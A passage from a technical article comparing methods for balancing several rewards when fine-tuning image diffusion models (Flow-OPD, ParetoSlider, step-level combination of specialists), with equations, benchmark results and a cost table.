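The student gets a detailed correction at every step, whereas GRPO assigns one number to each whole image. The second term works like a KL penalty, but it keeps the student close to a model that produces better-looking images than the base model does.

The two teachers can still disagree. For a given prompt and noisy image, the prediction that minimises this loss is

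$$\frac{v_{\text{specialist}} + \lambda\,v_{\text{aesthetic}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, for example, the specialist has 80% of the influence and the aesthetic teacher 20%. The developer still sets the balance, but between two predictions instead of two scores.

The student with a merged start nearly matched the best specialist on GenEval and PickScore and slightly beat it on the other two measures. Adding the aesthetic teacher raised ImageReward from 1.26 to 1.36. But the student with a supervised start kept almost none of the PickScore gain.

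Merging may explain much of the improvement. Before any distillation, the starting model, which appears to be the merged one, beat mixed-reward training in six of the seven categories of T2I-CompBench, a separate test of prompt following. Further GRPO training lowered the starting model's score in six categories, while Flow-OPD raised it in all seven. The starting model's results also support averaging across different kinds of objectives better than Rame and colleagues' image test does.

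The comparison with mixed rewards is limited because Fang and colleagues used one fixed ratio for the mixed run, and because Flow-OPD needs the specialists' training in addition to its own. Flow-OPD also routes each prompt as if it belonged to one task. A request for three cups with "TEA" written on them needs both counting and lettering, but only one of those two specialists would train the student on it.

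### Weights as an input

The methods described so far produce a model with a fixed balance between objectives, although a developer can merge the specialists again in different proportions. *ParetoSlider* (Golan, Finkelson and colleagues, 2026) lets the user change the balance for each image. Its generator takes the prompt and a list of weights $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_M$, which add up to 1, as input.

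During training, they draw random weights for each prompt, generate a group of images with those weights, and compute a separate advantage for each reward. Each advantage sets a separate DiffusionNFT weight $q_m$, and the total loss is the weighted sum of the losses for the separate rewards. Because the weights add up to 1, this is the same as one DiffusionNFT loss with

$$q = \sum_m \omega_m q_m.$$

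Conflicting rewards can cancel out. If an image has $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_2 = 0.1$, equal weights give $q = 0.5$ and the image has no effect at the first update. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give $q = 0.74$, so the model moves towards the image. The network learns different behaviour for each setting of the weights.

Golan and colleagues tested the method on image generation, image editing and video generation. In their plots of photorealism against sketch style, the adjustable model scored higher on both rewards than models trained separately with fixed weights. In editing, it also outperformed five such models at preserving the source image while following the instruction. As the weight on the instruction increased, a portrait gradually turned into an armoured warrior and lost small details such as freckles.

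These results rely on the same kinds of automatic scores that were used as training rewards. It is also unclear why one adjustable model should beat models that each specialise in one balance. Normalising the rewards separately doesn't seem to be the main reason, because an adjustable version that combined them before normalising covered a similar range.

A slider is most useful when the objectives conflict, as with sketches and photographs. If one generator can satisfy both objectives, users need a better model more than a choice between two incomplete ones. Flow-OPD's student model, for instance, scored 0.93 on both GenEval and lettering.

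### Combining models at every denoising step

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep the specialists separate and combine their predictions during generation. Each specialist $i$ gives a bell curve $p_i$ for the next denoising step. Under their training objective, the best specialist for reward $i$ is proportional to $p_{\text{base}}\,e^{A_i/\lambda}$, where $A_i$ is the advantage of that step and $\lambda$ the strength of the KL penalty. With user weights $w_i$ that add up to 1, the best combined model is then

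$$p \propto p_{\text{base}}\,e^{\sum_i w_i A_i/\lambda} \propto \prod_i p_i^{\,w_i}.$$

The product of bell curves is another bell curve, with variance $\sigma^2$ and centre $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sum_i\frac{w_i}{\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \mu = \sigma^2\sum_i\frac{w_i\,\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

If the specialists have equal variances, the combined centre is the weighted average of their centres. Otherwise, a smaller variance gives a specialist more influence. For example, with equal weights, centres at 0 and 3, and variances of 1 and 0.5, the combined centre is 2.

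As Zhang and colleagues emphasise, this formula adds no approximation error, but only for their own step-level objective, which scores a step by how good the image would be if the base model finished it. Ordinary training scores the images that the trained model finishes itself. Every specialist must also have reached its optimum with the same base model and penalty; otherwise the formula is only approximate.

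They report better results on Stable Diffusion than earlier methods that combine models during generation. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaging models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights, but doubled the computation needed to run the model.

### Costs and control

| Method | Training | Generation | Who chooses the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift limit | One run, often longer with a KL penalty | Ordinary | Developer, before training |
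| Rewarded soups | One run per reward | Ordinary | Developer or user, after training |
| Flow-OPD | Several specialists, then distillation | Ordinary | Developer, before distillation |
| ParetoSlider | One run covering many balances | Nearly ordinary | User, for each image |
| Step-level combination | One run per reward | One prediction per specialist at each step | User, for each image |

For a service that generates millions of images, the computation needed per image may matter most. With three specialists, step-level combination needs about three times the computation for every image, while averaged weights or a distilled student add none. For someone who already has the specialists and needs only a few images, step-level combination may take less computation overall because it requires no further training.

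User control suits choices that affect only the user, such as how sketch-like a picture should be, but not safety, because a user could set the safety weight to zero. Separate specialists have the same weakness on a user's own computer, where the user can leave out the safety specialist as easily as switch off safety guidance.
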